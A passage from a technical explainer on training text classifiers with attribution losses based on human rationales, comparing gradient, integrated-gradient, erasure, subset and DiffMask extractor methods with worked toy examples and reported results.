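| Base loss | 85.1 | 70.5 |
| Gate loss | 85.2 | 71.4 |
| Order loss | 86.2 | 71.5 |
| Gate and order combined | 86.1 | 72.6 |

The gate loss had little effect on SST, where the lexicon marks fewer than one word per sentence on average and a sentence rarely has more than one marked word to choose between. The event detection rationales needed no extra annotation, because a program marked every word that was labelled as naming an event anywhere in the training data.

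They then removed 30% of the marked words in the event rationales at random. The base loss lost nearly all its benefit, while the order loss lost little. When they instead marked extra words at random, the base loss did worse than ordinary training before the extra marks reached 10%, but the gate loss lost only 0.6 points at 15%. The base loss is therefore a risky default if the rationales come from a keyword list. In few-shot tests, Chen and colleagues found that all these losses beat ordinary training on average, but by less than most versions of their own methods did.

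### When the gradient vanishes

A word can have a tiny gradient even when the model relies on it heavily. How often this happens depends on J. The table shows the squared score of the genre for four choices of J.

| What the score measures | (1, 1), "superb western" | (3, 3), "superb western" | (1, 1), "superb musical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Gradient of the correct class's log-probability | 0.014 | 0.00006 | 0.25 |
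| Gradient of the sum of all log-probabilities | 0.58 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.063 |

Going from (1, 1) to (3, 3) triples the weight on the genre, but the penalty on the correct class's log-probability falls by a factor of about 260, because the gradient of that log-probability is w₂(1 − p) and p has risen from 0.881 to 0.998. Ordinary training makes a model more confident, so this attribution loss can fall without any change in which words the model uses. Training with α = 0 while still logging L_int tests for this. If L_int falls just as fast, its decline in the real run is no evidence that the rationales had an effect.

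The problem is worse with few labels, since a large model soon assigns probabilities close to 1 to the correct classes of a handful of training examples. Chen and colleagues recommend training on labels alone before adding L_int, because a model that can already do the task should be better at recognising the rationales. But if J is the correct class's log-probability, most of its gradient may have disappeared by the time L_int is added.

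Ross and colleagues' sum over classes does not shrink in this way, but it is zero when p = 0.5. In the last column of the table, the penalty is zero even though the genre completely cancels out the verdict. With more than two classes, the same happens when all of them are equally likely. An untrained classifier therefore gets almost no penalty, and a trained one can lower its penalty by becoming less certain. Comparing the model's average confidence with and without the attribution loss would show whether this is happening.

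Using the logit avoids both problems in this example. With several classes, a single logit is ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average logit from the correct class's logit removes the ambiguity. Dividing by the sentence total, as Huang and colleagues do, also helps in a two-class model, because confidence scales every word's gradient by the same factor, which the division cancels.

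None of this helps when the gradient vanishes inside the network. Suppose a layer counts positive words but stops at one. A review with both "superb" and "wonderful" gets a count of 1, and changing either word's vector slightly doesn't change it. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the count depends only on these two words. This problem, called saturation, can also leave a shortcut unpenalized.

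### Integrated gradients with target values

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The attribution score for input xᵢ is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂J(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where x′ is an uninformative baseline and t moves from the baseline to the real input. A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its vector. In the saturated layer, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so "superb" and "wonderful" get 0.5 each. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

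Their loss compares the scores with chosen targets:

L_int = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

They set the target tᵢ to 0 for words the model should ignore and to 1 for words it should use. All other words are exempt.

Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. After ordinary training, the model gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. With a target of 0 for words that name identity groups, the probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144, and F1 on the original test set rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing all the identity words with one placeholder lowered F1 to 0.607, perhaps because this removed information the model needed. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the zero target may make the model miss comments that use an identity word as an insult.

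They also tried a target of 1 for a list of toxic words, using small samples of the 95,692 training comments. With 1% or 5% of the comments, accuracy was much higher than with ordinary training, but the advantage shrank as the samples grew. The result is less impressive because they tuned the loss weight on a development set of about 32,000 labelled comments, far more than the 960 or so in the smallest training sample. Both models also started out less accurate than a simple rule that called a comment toxic if it contained a listed word, so it is worth testing a keyword list as a classifier before using it as a source of rationales.

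Scores usually can't reach a target of 1. Their sum is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1, and two toxic words can't both score 1 unless other words have negative scores. In the 1% sample, the average scores of five listed words were only 0.04 to 0.14. The loss therefore never reaches zero and keeps pushing the model towards greater certainty.

Training with integrated gradients is slow. Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 steps, which increased training time from 1 minute to 30. Ten steps took 6 minutes. To save time, they also treated the inputs along the path as constants, so the attribution loss did not update the word vectors directly. It is faster to add the loss only at the end, by training a finished model further. Two epochs (passes through the data) of this removed most of the bias, although the results were slightly worse than those of a model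 trained with both losses from the start.

### Controlling gradients around each example

A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input, and in a deep network it can change sharply a short distance away. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a region around each example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Its attribution loss is

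L_int = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇J(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and ξ is a change of size less than ε. If this maximum is δ, moving the irrelevant features anywhere within the region changes J by at most δ · ε. A small gradient at x alone does not guarantee this bound.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they test three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, as an attacker would. Cert-R4 calculates a limit that no change in the region can exceed. Words can't change by small amounts, so for text, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 replace known misleading words with others from the same list, which means they need that list as well as the rationales.

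The six datasets comprise five of images and one of film reviews. For the reviews, Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT on average and on the worst group of reviews:

| Training | Average | Worst group |
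|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| The same, averaged over randomly altered reviews | 74.0 | 68.6 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 | 83.0 |

The worst-group results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 12 points for Adv-R4 and 20 for the original penalty. There are no results for Cert-R4 on this dataset.

Some of the improvement may come from the choice of J. For text, Ghitu and colleagues differentiate the task loss, so J is the correct class's log-probability, whose gradient vanishes when the model is confident. The film classifier with weights (3, 3) therefore has a penalty of only 0.00006 on "superb western". Replacing "western" with "musical" makes the model uncertain and raises the penalty to 2.25, which reveals that the model depends on the misleading word.

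R4 also did well on photographs of skin lesions, where many benign examples contain coloured patches. The original penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Rand-R4 raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2% and average accuracy to 87.3%.

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can prevent a model from learning shortcuts when only 20% of the training examples have annotations. They tested it on two image datasets with an artificial patch in the corner. On the digits, Cert-R4 stayed accurate until no annotations were left, while the older methods' accuracy fell quickly as annotations were removed. However, they had also reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of annotations. When they left it unchanged, the older methods' accuracy on the digits hardly depended on the number of annotations, so much of the decline may have come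 from the weaker weight decay. Researchers therefore need to compare a gradient penalty with weight decay alone, at several strengths, before attributing any improvement to the rationales.

The quality of the annotations mattered more than their number. Enlarging the areas marked as irrelevant to cover useful features did the most damage, while shrinking them had little effect. Gold rationales that omit evidence have the same effect as enlarging those areas, so it is safer to penalise only the words that are clearly irrelevant.

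## Using an erasure-based loss

Erasure measures a word's influence by removing the word, running the model again and comparing the two predictions. Because removing a word is a large change, erasure can detect the word's influence even when its gradient vanishes.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed a word by setting its vector to zero and scored it by the relative increase in the model's loss on the correct label. If removing a word lowers the probability of that label from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss −ln p rises from 0.105 to 0.693, so the word scores 5.6.

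A negative score means the model does better without the word. One negative film review reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing "revelatory" reduced the model's loss by 90%, giving the word a score of −0.90.

These scores are hard to compare between models because they are divided by the model's original loss, which is tiny when the model is confident. "Masterpiece" scored 104 on average in the most accurate of three networks and 3.3 in the least accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that the better network is more sensitive to sentiment words, but some of the difference may come from its smaller loss.

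Erasure also has a more basic defect. Models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, such as a sentence with a gap in it. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun.", to which a classifier assigned a 0.979 probability of being positive. When the second comma was replaced with a padding token, which normally fills unused space after a text, the probability fell to 0.890. An attribution loss based on such scores would penalise the model for relying on the comma, even though the gap caused most of the drop.

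### Averaging over replacement words

Input Marginalization, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, fills the hole with words that could plausibly stand there. BERT learned to guess hidden words during its original training, so it can supply a probability q(u) for every word u in its vocabulary. The program puts each candidate into the sentence, records the classifier's probability for the correct label y, and takes the weighted average:

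m = Σᵤ q(u) · p(y | x with u in place of xᵢ)

The attribution score is the resulting drop in log-odds:

aᵢ = log₂ odds(p(y | x)) − log₂ odds(m), where odds(p) = p/(1 − p)

A score of 1 means that losing the word halves the odds of the correct label. When the padding token replaces the comma, the comma scores 2.53. In that position, BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002. The classifier outputs 0.977 for the sentence with "a" and 0.457 for the sentence with "not". If we assume the comma has all the remaining probability, m is 0.978 and the comma scores only 0.07.

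Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of each word. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with Input Marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. The ten highest-scoring words in a sentence included 72% of the positive words with Input Marginalization and 64% with zero erasure.

The method takes a lot of computation because BERT's vocabulary provides 30,522 candidates for each position. Ignoring candidates with a probability below 0.00001 leaves 791 per position on average and hardly changes the scores. Scoring the nine words of the playlist request would still take about 7,000 forward passes, far too many to run at every training step.

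### Comparing the rationale with other words

Chen and colleagues, who published their comparison in December 2023, made the method cheap enough for training by scoring the whole rationale at once and sampling a limited number of replacements. For the playlist request, with "add" and "playlist" marked, the steps are:

1. Replace every marked token, which might give "sell step to me to the 50 clásicos river".
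2. Choose the same number of unmarked tokens at random and replace those, which might give "add green to me to the 50 under playlist".
3. Repeat both steps to get a set of sentences of each kind. The size of the sets is a hyperparameter.
4. Run the model on all the sentences. Let m_R be the weighted sum of the correct label's probabilities when the rationale is missing, and m_N the same sum when other words are missing.
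5. Compute the two attribution scores, a_R = log₂ odds(p) − log₂ odds(m_R) and a_N = log₂ odds(p) − log₂ odds(m_N), where p is the probability for the original request.
6. Compute the attribution loss, L_int = max(a_N − a_R + ε, 0).

The original request's term appears in both scores, so it cancels:

a_N − a_R = log₂ odds(m_R) − log₂ odds(m_N)

The loss therefore depends only on the altered sentences. With ε = 1, it is zero once the odds after replacing other words are at least twice the odds after replacing the rationale. Chen and colleagues searched values of ε from 0.01 to 10 and selected values from 0.01 to 4. An ε of 0.01 requires a ratio of just 1.007, so the odds after replacing the rationale need only be slightly lower, while an ε of 4 requires a ratio of 16.

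The loss uses a margin because unmarked words often carry useful information. Driving a_N to zero would train the model to ignore "50 clásicos", even though a playlist's name is reasonable evidence that the request is about a playlist. With the margin, these words can keep their influence as long as the rationale has more.

Replacing all the marked words together also helps with saturation, as in the review with both "superb" and "wonderful", where replacing only one of them changes nothing. Shortcuts are easier to miss because the unmarked words are chosen at random. If the playlist classifier relies on "50", a random choice of two of the seven unmarked words includes it only 29% of the time. In a 100-token review with one marked token, the chance of replacing any particular unmarked token is about 1%, so finding a one-word shortcut takes many draws.

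A request with no marked keywords, such as "will it rain in Paris", gets a constant loss of ε, which doesn't affect training but inflates the average loss in the log. In "play music", every word is a keyword, so there are no other words to compare them with. The simplest fix is to leave both kinds of request out of L_int.

In step 4, each altered sentence's weight is the average probability of its replacement words. Chen and colleagues use the average instead of Kim and colleagues' product because, with many marked words, a product lets one sentence dominate the sum. But the formula Chen and colleagues print does not divide by the total weight. BERT can predict a word like "to" more easily than "playlist", so the unmarked words may get larger weights. The larger weights alone can make m_N larger than m_R and bring the loss to zero, even if the model ignores the rationale.

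With equal weights of 1/30,522, the totals match but the sums are tiny, so odds(m) is almost equal to m and the loss compares probabilities instead of odds. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 without the other words and 0.5 without the rationale, the gap is 0.85 instead of 3.17. Dividing each sum by its total weight fixes both problems.

### The loss on the film classifier

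In the two-word film classifier, the simplest way to erase a word is to set its input to 0. The log-odds are the logit divided by ln 2, so for "superb western" a_R is w₁/0.693 and a_N is w₂/0.693. With ε = 1, the loss is:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | a_R | a_N | a_N − a_R + ε | L_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.89 | 0 | −1.89 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
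| (3, 3) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 1 | 1 |

The loss ranks the original three settings correctly. It stays at 1 when the weights grow from (1, 1) to (3, 3), whereas the penalty on the gradient of the correct class's log-probability almost disappeared. It also avoids the sign problem that raw gradients had on "dreadful musical". Erasing "dreadful" makes the negative label less likely, so the word gets a positive score.

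With a learning rate of 0.1 and α = 1, one training step changes the weights on both words, from (1, 1) to (1.156, 0.868). At the same settings, the squared-gradient penalty lowered the weight on the verdict to 0.980.

The margin ε determines where this stops. The loss reaches zero when w₁ exceeds w₂ by 0.69, for example at (1.35, 0.65). The classifier then gives "superb musical" a 0.67 probability of being positive, which is correct but less confident than the 0.88 at (2, 0), because the genre still affects the prediction. If the unmarked words are known to be misleading, a larger ε is worth trying.

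### Which replacement words work best?

Chen and colleagues tried four ways of choosing replacements:

| Strategy | Replacement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | BERT's mask token | 1 |
| BERT | The words BERT considers most likely in that position | BERT's probability |
| Word frequency | Random words, with common words more likely | The word's frequency |
| Uniform | Random words, all equally likely | 1/30,522 |

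Fluent replacements are better for interpreting a model. Kim and colleagues found that choosing replacement words uniformly failed to give accurate interpretations, and that choosing them by word frequency gave only slightly clearer ones. A BERT they had trained further on film reviews gave the best results. It lowered the score of "film" in one sentence from 0.256 to 0.007, presumably because it had learned which words usually appear there.

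Random replacement words often worked better for training than BERT's. In 1-shot intent classification, for instance, uniform replacement reached 75.8% accuracy and BERT's words 70.9%, though BERT's words did better in some other settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's replacements may leave the meaning intact. If "add" becomes "put" and "playlist" becomes "collection", the request has the same intent, but the loss trains the model to be less confident in it. Lower confidence is appropriate with random words because they remove most of the evidence for the intent.

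This can seriously harm the film classifier. Suppose BERT replaces "superb" with "excellent", for which x₁ is also 1. The prediction doesn't change, so a_R is 0 whatever the weights are. The loss is then max(w₂/0.693 + 1, 0), which is 1 for the best classifier, (2, 0). Minimising the loss lowers the weight on the genre to −0.69, so the classifier learns to treat "western" as a sign of a negative review.

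Awkward sentences may also matter less in training because the model gets used to them. Kim and colleagues rejected the mask token because a classifier never sees it during ordinary training, but under the erasure loss the model sees masked or scrambled sentences at every step. The model also can't reduce the loss just by reacting to the number of masks, since both kinds of altered sentence contain the same number. However, its behaviour on scrambled text may not carry over to normal requests, so scores based on the replacements used in training are weak evidence that it now relies on the rationale.

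A practical compromise is to use random words as replacements but exclude any on the rationale list for the same label. Otherwise a program may replace "playlist" with "album", which is also a keyword for AddToPlaylist.

### Training on altered sentences

Because the original request cancels out, L_int changes only the model's predictions for altered sentences. It raises the probability of AddToPlaylist for "add green to me to the 50 under playlist" and lowers it for "sell step to me to the 50 clásicos river". Raising the first probability is similar to adding the altered request to the training set with its original label, so the model learns from a single labelled request that many variations have the same intent.

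Chen and colleagues suspect that the method helps by "introducing more similar inputs to the model" when data is scarce. This would explain why its advantage shrinks on the full training set, which already contains many similar requests.

Their own measurements fit this explanation. In 1-shot intent classification, they checked whether the rationale had a higher score than the other words in each test request:

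| Training | Requests where the rationale scores higher | Accuracy on those requests | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.6% | 68.9% | 37.9% |
| Erasure loss | 85.3% | 78.0% | 36.6% |

After ordinary training, the rationale already came first in most requests, and the attribution loss raised that proportion by less than four points. That change alone would have raised overall accuracy by about one point, but the reported gain was ten. A wider gap between the two scores might explain some of the difference, but so might the extra sentences. To separate these two effects, researchers need to compare the loss with training directly on the altered sentences, without attribution scores.

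In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model with ordinary training classified "add karusellen to jazz brasileiro" as PlayMusic, and the words other than "add" had the higher score, at 2.355. The erasure loss reduced that score to 0.544 and corrected the prediction. In another example, the prediction for "what are the movie schedules" changed from SearchCreativeWork to the correct SearchScreeningEvent, and the other words' score fell from 2.172 to 1.465. The prediction and the score improved together in both cases, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

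### Time and memory

If each set contains K sentences, a training step runs the model on the original sentence for L_task and 2K altered ones for L_int, or 2K + 1 in total. With K = 10, that is 21 sentences, whereas scoring each word of the playlist request separately with ten replacements would take 91. The mask strategy needs as few as three, because there is only one way to mask the whole rationale and a single random choice of other words can serve as the comparison.

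All these sentences also need a backward pass, so a step takes roughly 2K + 1 times as long if the hardware is already fully used. With short requests and small batches, a graphics processor can run many of the sentences in parallel, so the slowdown will be smaller. A gradient penalty roughly doubles the time per step.

The erasure loss needs only an ordinary backward pass through the altered sentences, not double backpropagation, so it is easier to add to existing training code. Using BERT to choose replacements adds more passes, but the program can run those once before training because BERT's suggestions don't depend on the classifier's current parameters.

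### Penalising every word outside the rationale

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, had trained on erasure scores four years earlier, but they deleted text without replacing it. They scored each word by deleting several phrases that contained it and averaging the effects, so that the remaining sentences would be less strange. In long reviews, they deleted and scored whole sentences.

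Their loss has two parts. One is the total absolute score of everything outside the rationale, averaged over the classes. In the film classifier, this is 0 for (2, 0), 0.15 for (1, 1) and 0.38 for (0, 2). Because it measures changes in probability instead of log-odds, it falls to 0.045 for (3, 3), so it can be small for a confident model that still relies on a shortcut. It also has no margin, and pushes the scores of all words outside the rationale towards zero, including useful ones.

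The other part of the loss applies to the text that remains when the rationale is deleted. It rewards a large change in the correct label's probability and an even spread of scores over the remaining words. Because the formula uses the absolute size of the change, it rewards an increase in probability as much as a decrease. If deleting the rationale made the model more confident in the correct label, the loss would reinforce this mistake. A margin loss like the one Chen and colleagues use avoids this problem because it depends on the direction of the change.

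Du and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 1,500 film reviews and on 4,000 beer reviews. For the beer reviews, the task was to judge the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with their loss, averaged over three runs.

| Test data | Convolutional network | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from the same collection | 93.7 → 93.8 | 93.2 → 94.3 | 94.7 → 94.5 |
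| Film reviews from Kaggle | 74.3 → 78.4 | 73.6 → 75.7 | 74.7 → 75.2 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 60.7 → 63.2 | 62.6 → 63.8 | 64.8 → 65.7 |
| Beer reviews from the same collection | 94.9 → 94.2 | 94.5 → 94.8 | 94.3 → 94.5 |
| Beer reviews without sentences on taste or smell | 92.1 → 92.7 | 91.5 → 92.3 | 91.0 → 91.2 |

Accuracy barely changed on reviews from the training collections and improved more on the other film reviews, but human rationales don't explain all of the improvement. For reviews without a rationale, Du and colleagues penalised the scores of all the text. When they used no rationales, this penalty still raised the convolutional network's accuracy on the Kaggle reviews by 1.4 points, about a third of the 4.1 points gained with the full method. Adding the rationales to the training set as extra examples, with no attribution loss, raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

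About 500 rationales worked as well as all 1,500. Accuracy on the other film reviews dropped significantly when 10% of the marks were wrong, while removing marks did less harm. Ghitu and colleagues found almost the opposite on images, where treating useful areas as irrelevant did the most damage. This may be because the reviews, which average nearly 800 words, tend to express the same opinion several times, so an incomplete rationale still leaves the model enough to learn from.

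The method was slow as well. Training the convolutional network on film reviews took 18.1 minutes instead of 2.5.

### Testing which parts are enough

An attribution loss can also be based on sufficiency, the test that keeps only part of the input. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to images, using human-drawn object outlines as the rationales.

A program divides each image into 50 regions. It then searches for the region that best supports the prediction by itself, adds the region that helps most in combination with it, and continues up to ten regions. Let F(S) measure how well a set of regions S supports the prediction. The loss has two terms:

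- **Deviation loss:** If the top-ranked region v₁ lies mostly outside the outline, the loss is F({v₁}). Otherwise it is zero.
- **Redundancy loss:** For each lower-ranked region outside the outline, the loss is the increase in F from adding that region, minus an allowance γ. It is zero if the increase is smaller than γ.

If F is the probability of the correct label, the film classifier with weights (0, 2) has a deviation loss of 0.88 on "superb western", because the genre alone produces that probability. With weights (1.1, 0.9), the verdict ranks first, so the deviation loss is zero. Adding the genre still raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.88. The redundancy loss penalises only the part of this 0.13 increase that exceeds γ, so it allows some influence from unmarked evidence, as the margin loss does.

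The search picks whole regions, so it has no useful gradient. The program treats the chosen regions as fixed and differentiates only the model's output on the masked images. To save time, it computes the loss every ten steps, and only for images that the model already classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75.

The February version reports these accuracies on two image collections. CLIP, ViT and ResNet are widely used image models. Both attribution losses used the same outlines.

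| Training | CLIP, Saliency-Bench | ViT, Saliency-Bench | ResNet, Saliency-Bench | CLIP, ImageNet-S | ViT, ImageNet-S | ResNet, ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.8 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 79.7 | 67.1 | 70.7 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 60.3 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 79.0 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Subset-based loss | 65.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 79.7 | 72.1 | 72.5 |

The gains over training on labels alone ranged from nothing to more than five points. The top-ranked evidence also fell inside the outline more often. For ViT on Saliency-Bench, the share of images where it did so rose from 44% to 55%. That measurement used the guided method, but the revised version also reports an improvement under several unguided methods.

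Chen, Sun and colleagues also trained a model to operate Android phones, using a box around the correct button as the rationale. The proportion of successful clicks rose from 84.61% to 89.23%. These percentages match 55 and 58 successes out of 65, so the improvement may be three clicks, and it comes from a single training run. As a control, they trained another model without the attribution loss, but sometimes blurred or blanked the screen outside the same boxes. The control model's main evidence fell inside the box on 84.6% of tasks, compared with 81.5% after ordinary training and 86.2% with the attribution loss. The control therefore achieved most of the improvement in the location of the evidence without computing any attribution scores.

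The image experiments took 1.8 to 10.9 times as long per epoch as ordinary training, even with the loss computed only every tenth step. Neither experiment used text classification. In that setting, the regions would be words or phrases, and a search over them would also require choosing what to put in place of the erased text.

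## Using an extractor-based loss

Erasing words one set at a time takes many passes through the task model for every text. An extractor is a small second network that learns to predict which words the task model needs, so it can score every token in a single pass. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced an extractor called DiffMask, short for "differentiable masking". Chen and colleagues later built an attribution loss on it.

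### How DiffMask works

DiffMask explains a trained model without changing it. For each text:

1. The task model reads the text and makes a prediction. On the way, each layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state.
2. The extractor reads the hidden states and gives each token a gate zᵢ, which is 0 if the model can do without the token.
3. The program replaces each input vector xᵢ with zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b, where b is a baseline vector that stands in for missing tokens.
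4. The task model reads the masked text, and the program compares the two predictions.

The extractor has one small network per layer and keeps a token only if all of these networks select it. Training optimizes the replacement vector b along with the extractor, because a vector of zeros might carry information for the model.

The extractor's own loss has two terms:

L_ext = Σᵢ P(zᵢ ≠ 0) + λ·(D − m)

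The sum is the expected number of tokens kept, so minimising it masks as many tokens as possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new prediction is from the original, and m is the largest divergence allowed. The program raises λ when D is above m and lowers it, but never below zero, when D is below m. This loss does not use human rationales.

The two-word film classifier shows what the extractor learns. The table gives D for "superb western" when the baseline is zero:

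| Words kept | Weights (2, 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict only | 0 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Genre only | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With m = 0.1, the extractor keeps the verdict for (2, 0) and the genre for (0, 2), the words those classifiers use. For (1, 1) it can keep either word, so its scores may not show that the classifier uses both.

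The choice of m strongly affects which words the extractor masks. De Cao and colleagues allowed a divergence of 0.5 for sentiment classification. In this example, that would let the extractor mask both words, even though the probability of the correct label falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Before training on the scores, it is worth checking how much m lets the prediction change, given the number of classes and the model's usual confidence.

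A learned baseline can also go wrong with little data. Every training review in this example is positive, so b could push all predictions towards "positive" and make both words look unnecessary. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks and baseline to one sentence at a time, the program similarly masked every hidden state. A training set that covers all seven SNIPS intents makes this failure harder, because one vector can't stand for seven different labels.

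### Keeping the masking decision differentiable

A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train it. DiffMask makes the gates random instead. The extractor outputs a number γ for each token, and the program draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((ln(u/(1 − u)) + γ)/0.2)

z = max(0, 1.2s − 0.2)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a version of the Hard Concrete distribution. Stretching s to run from −0.2 to 1 and then cutting off the negative part makes exact zeros possible. With γ = 0, for example, u = 0.5 gives a gate of 0.4, while u = 0.3 gives exactly 0.

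For a given u, the gate changes smoothly with γ wherever it is above zero, so gradients can pass through it. The probability of keeping a token also changes smoothly with γ, and with these settings it is σ(γ + 0.32), or 0.58 when γ = 0. After training, the program multiplies this probability across layers to get the token's attribution score.

An exact zero matters because even a tiny gate would let through some information about the token. De Cao and colleagues also start γ near 5, which gives a probability of 0.995 in each layer, so the extractor keeps almost everything at first and gradually learns what to drop.

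### How faithful are the scores?

A set of words can be enough for a prediction without being all that the model used. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The network gives the same answer for a single 8 as for many longer sequences, so an exact search for the smallest sufficient set kept one 8 and discarded the rest. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias.

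DiffMask reduces it in two ways. The extractor has to apply the same rule to every text, and it can drop a token only if the hidden states show that it is unnecessary. In the counting task, where the correct scores for the hidden states are known, DiffMask's scores had an average divergence of 0.00 from them, compared with 0.27 for both the exact search and integrated gradients.

There are no known correct scores for BERT. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens barely changed its F1 on film reviews (38.3%, compared with 37.9% on the full text). This shows that the remaining tokens were enough to maintain its F1, but it is weaker evidence that they were the ones BERT used.

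### The ratio loss

Chen and colleagues use the extractor's scores aᵢ in the loss

L_int = Σ min(aᵢ/M − 1, 0)²

The sum is over the marked tokens, and M is the highest score of any unmarked token. Suppose two marked tokens score 0.2 and 0.6, and M is 0.5. The first adds (0.2/0.5 − 1)² = 0.36 and the second adds nothing because it is already above M, so the loss is 0.36. The loss reaches zero once every marked token scores at least M.

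This is the order loss that Huang and colleagues applied to gradients, with extractor scores in place of gradient shares. It also has no margin, so an extractor that gives every token the same score produces a loss of zero.

With few labels, the loss can be low even when the extractor barely distinguishes between words. In 1-shot intent classification, Chen and colleagues fitted an extractor to a model with ordinary training. For the request "rate the current chronic five stars", it gave five of the six words scores of at least 0.95, including "the". The marked words, "rate" and "stars", scored 0.99 and 0.95, and the highest score among the other words was 0.99. The ratio loss on this request would be only 0.002, although the model had chosen the wrong intent. A low L_int at the start of training may therefore mean that the extractor needs more training or a larger m.

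After training with the ratio loss, "stars" scored 0.99 and every other word scored 0.00, and the model chose the correct intent, RateBook. "Rate" lost its score along with the unmarked words. When M is close to zero, the loss depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers, so it is a poor measure of whether the model uses a word like "rate".

As with the erasure loss, the code should skip examples in which every token is marked, since they have no M. It should also leave BERT's special tokens out of M. Annotators never mark these tokens, but they were the most important positions when De Cao and colleagues masked hidden states instead of input words.

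### Alternating between the two networks

An extractor describes the task model to which it was fitted. If the task model changes, the scores can become stale: they may still point to words that the old model used. Chen and colleagues argue that updating both networks at once is risky for this reason, since nothing guarantees that the extractor keeps up. They train in turns:

1. Train the task model on labels alone.
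2. Freeze the task model and fit the extractor by minimising L_ext.
3. Freeze the extractor and train the task model on L_task + α·L_int.
4. Return to step 2 for the next round.

One-pass training stops after step 3. The table compares it with multi-round training, using accuracy for intents and F1 for slots. Each figure is the average of four runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training | 1-shot intents | 1-shot slots | 10-shot slots |
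|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.71 (7.30) | 38.14 (1.92) | 67.05 (0.58) |
| One pass | 66.75 (7.54) | 39.86 (1.53) | 67.28 (0.71) |
| Multi-round | 70.21 (8.57) | 41.32 (1.17) | 69.26 (0.53) |

The 10-shot result is the most convincing, because the two-point advantage of multi-round training is well above the variation between runs. The 3.5-point gain on 1-shot intents is larger but less certain, because individual runs differed by much more than that.

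Chen and colleagues also varied the number of rounds on 10-shot slot filling. Development and test scores tended to rise with more rounds, but three rounds did no better than one pass. They attribute the lack of gain to shorter total training time, as each round had only about 10 epochs for the extractor and 20 for the task model. Training time could also explain some of the later improvement, because every extra round adds more epochs. A fairer test would keep total epochs fixed and change only how often the extractor is refitted.

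The best settings also make the case against simultaneous updates less clear. For 1-shot intents, Chen and colleagues used 50 rounds of at most one epoch each, with a batch size of 24. The training set of about seven requests fits into one batch, so the task model made only one update per round. Alternating this often is very close to training both networks together. With more data, each round contains many updates, so the scores can become more out of date.

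Step 3 takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the task model and a small extra network, with no altered sentences or double backpropagation. Most of the extra compute goes to step 2, where every update requires a pass on the full text, another on the masked text, and a backward pass through the frozen task model to reach the gates. In their sentiment experiment, De Cao and colleagues trained BERT for 50 epochs and the extractor for 100.

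### How a frozen extractor changes the task model

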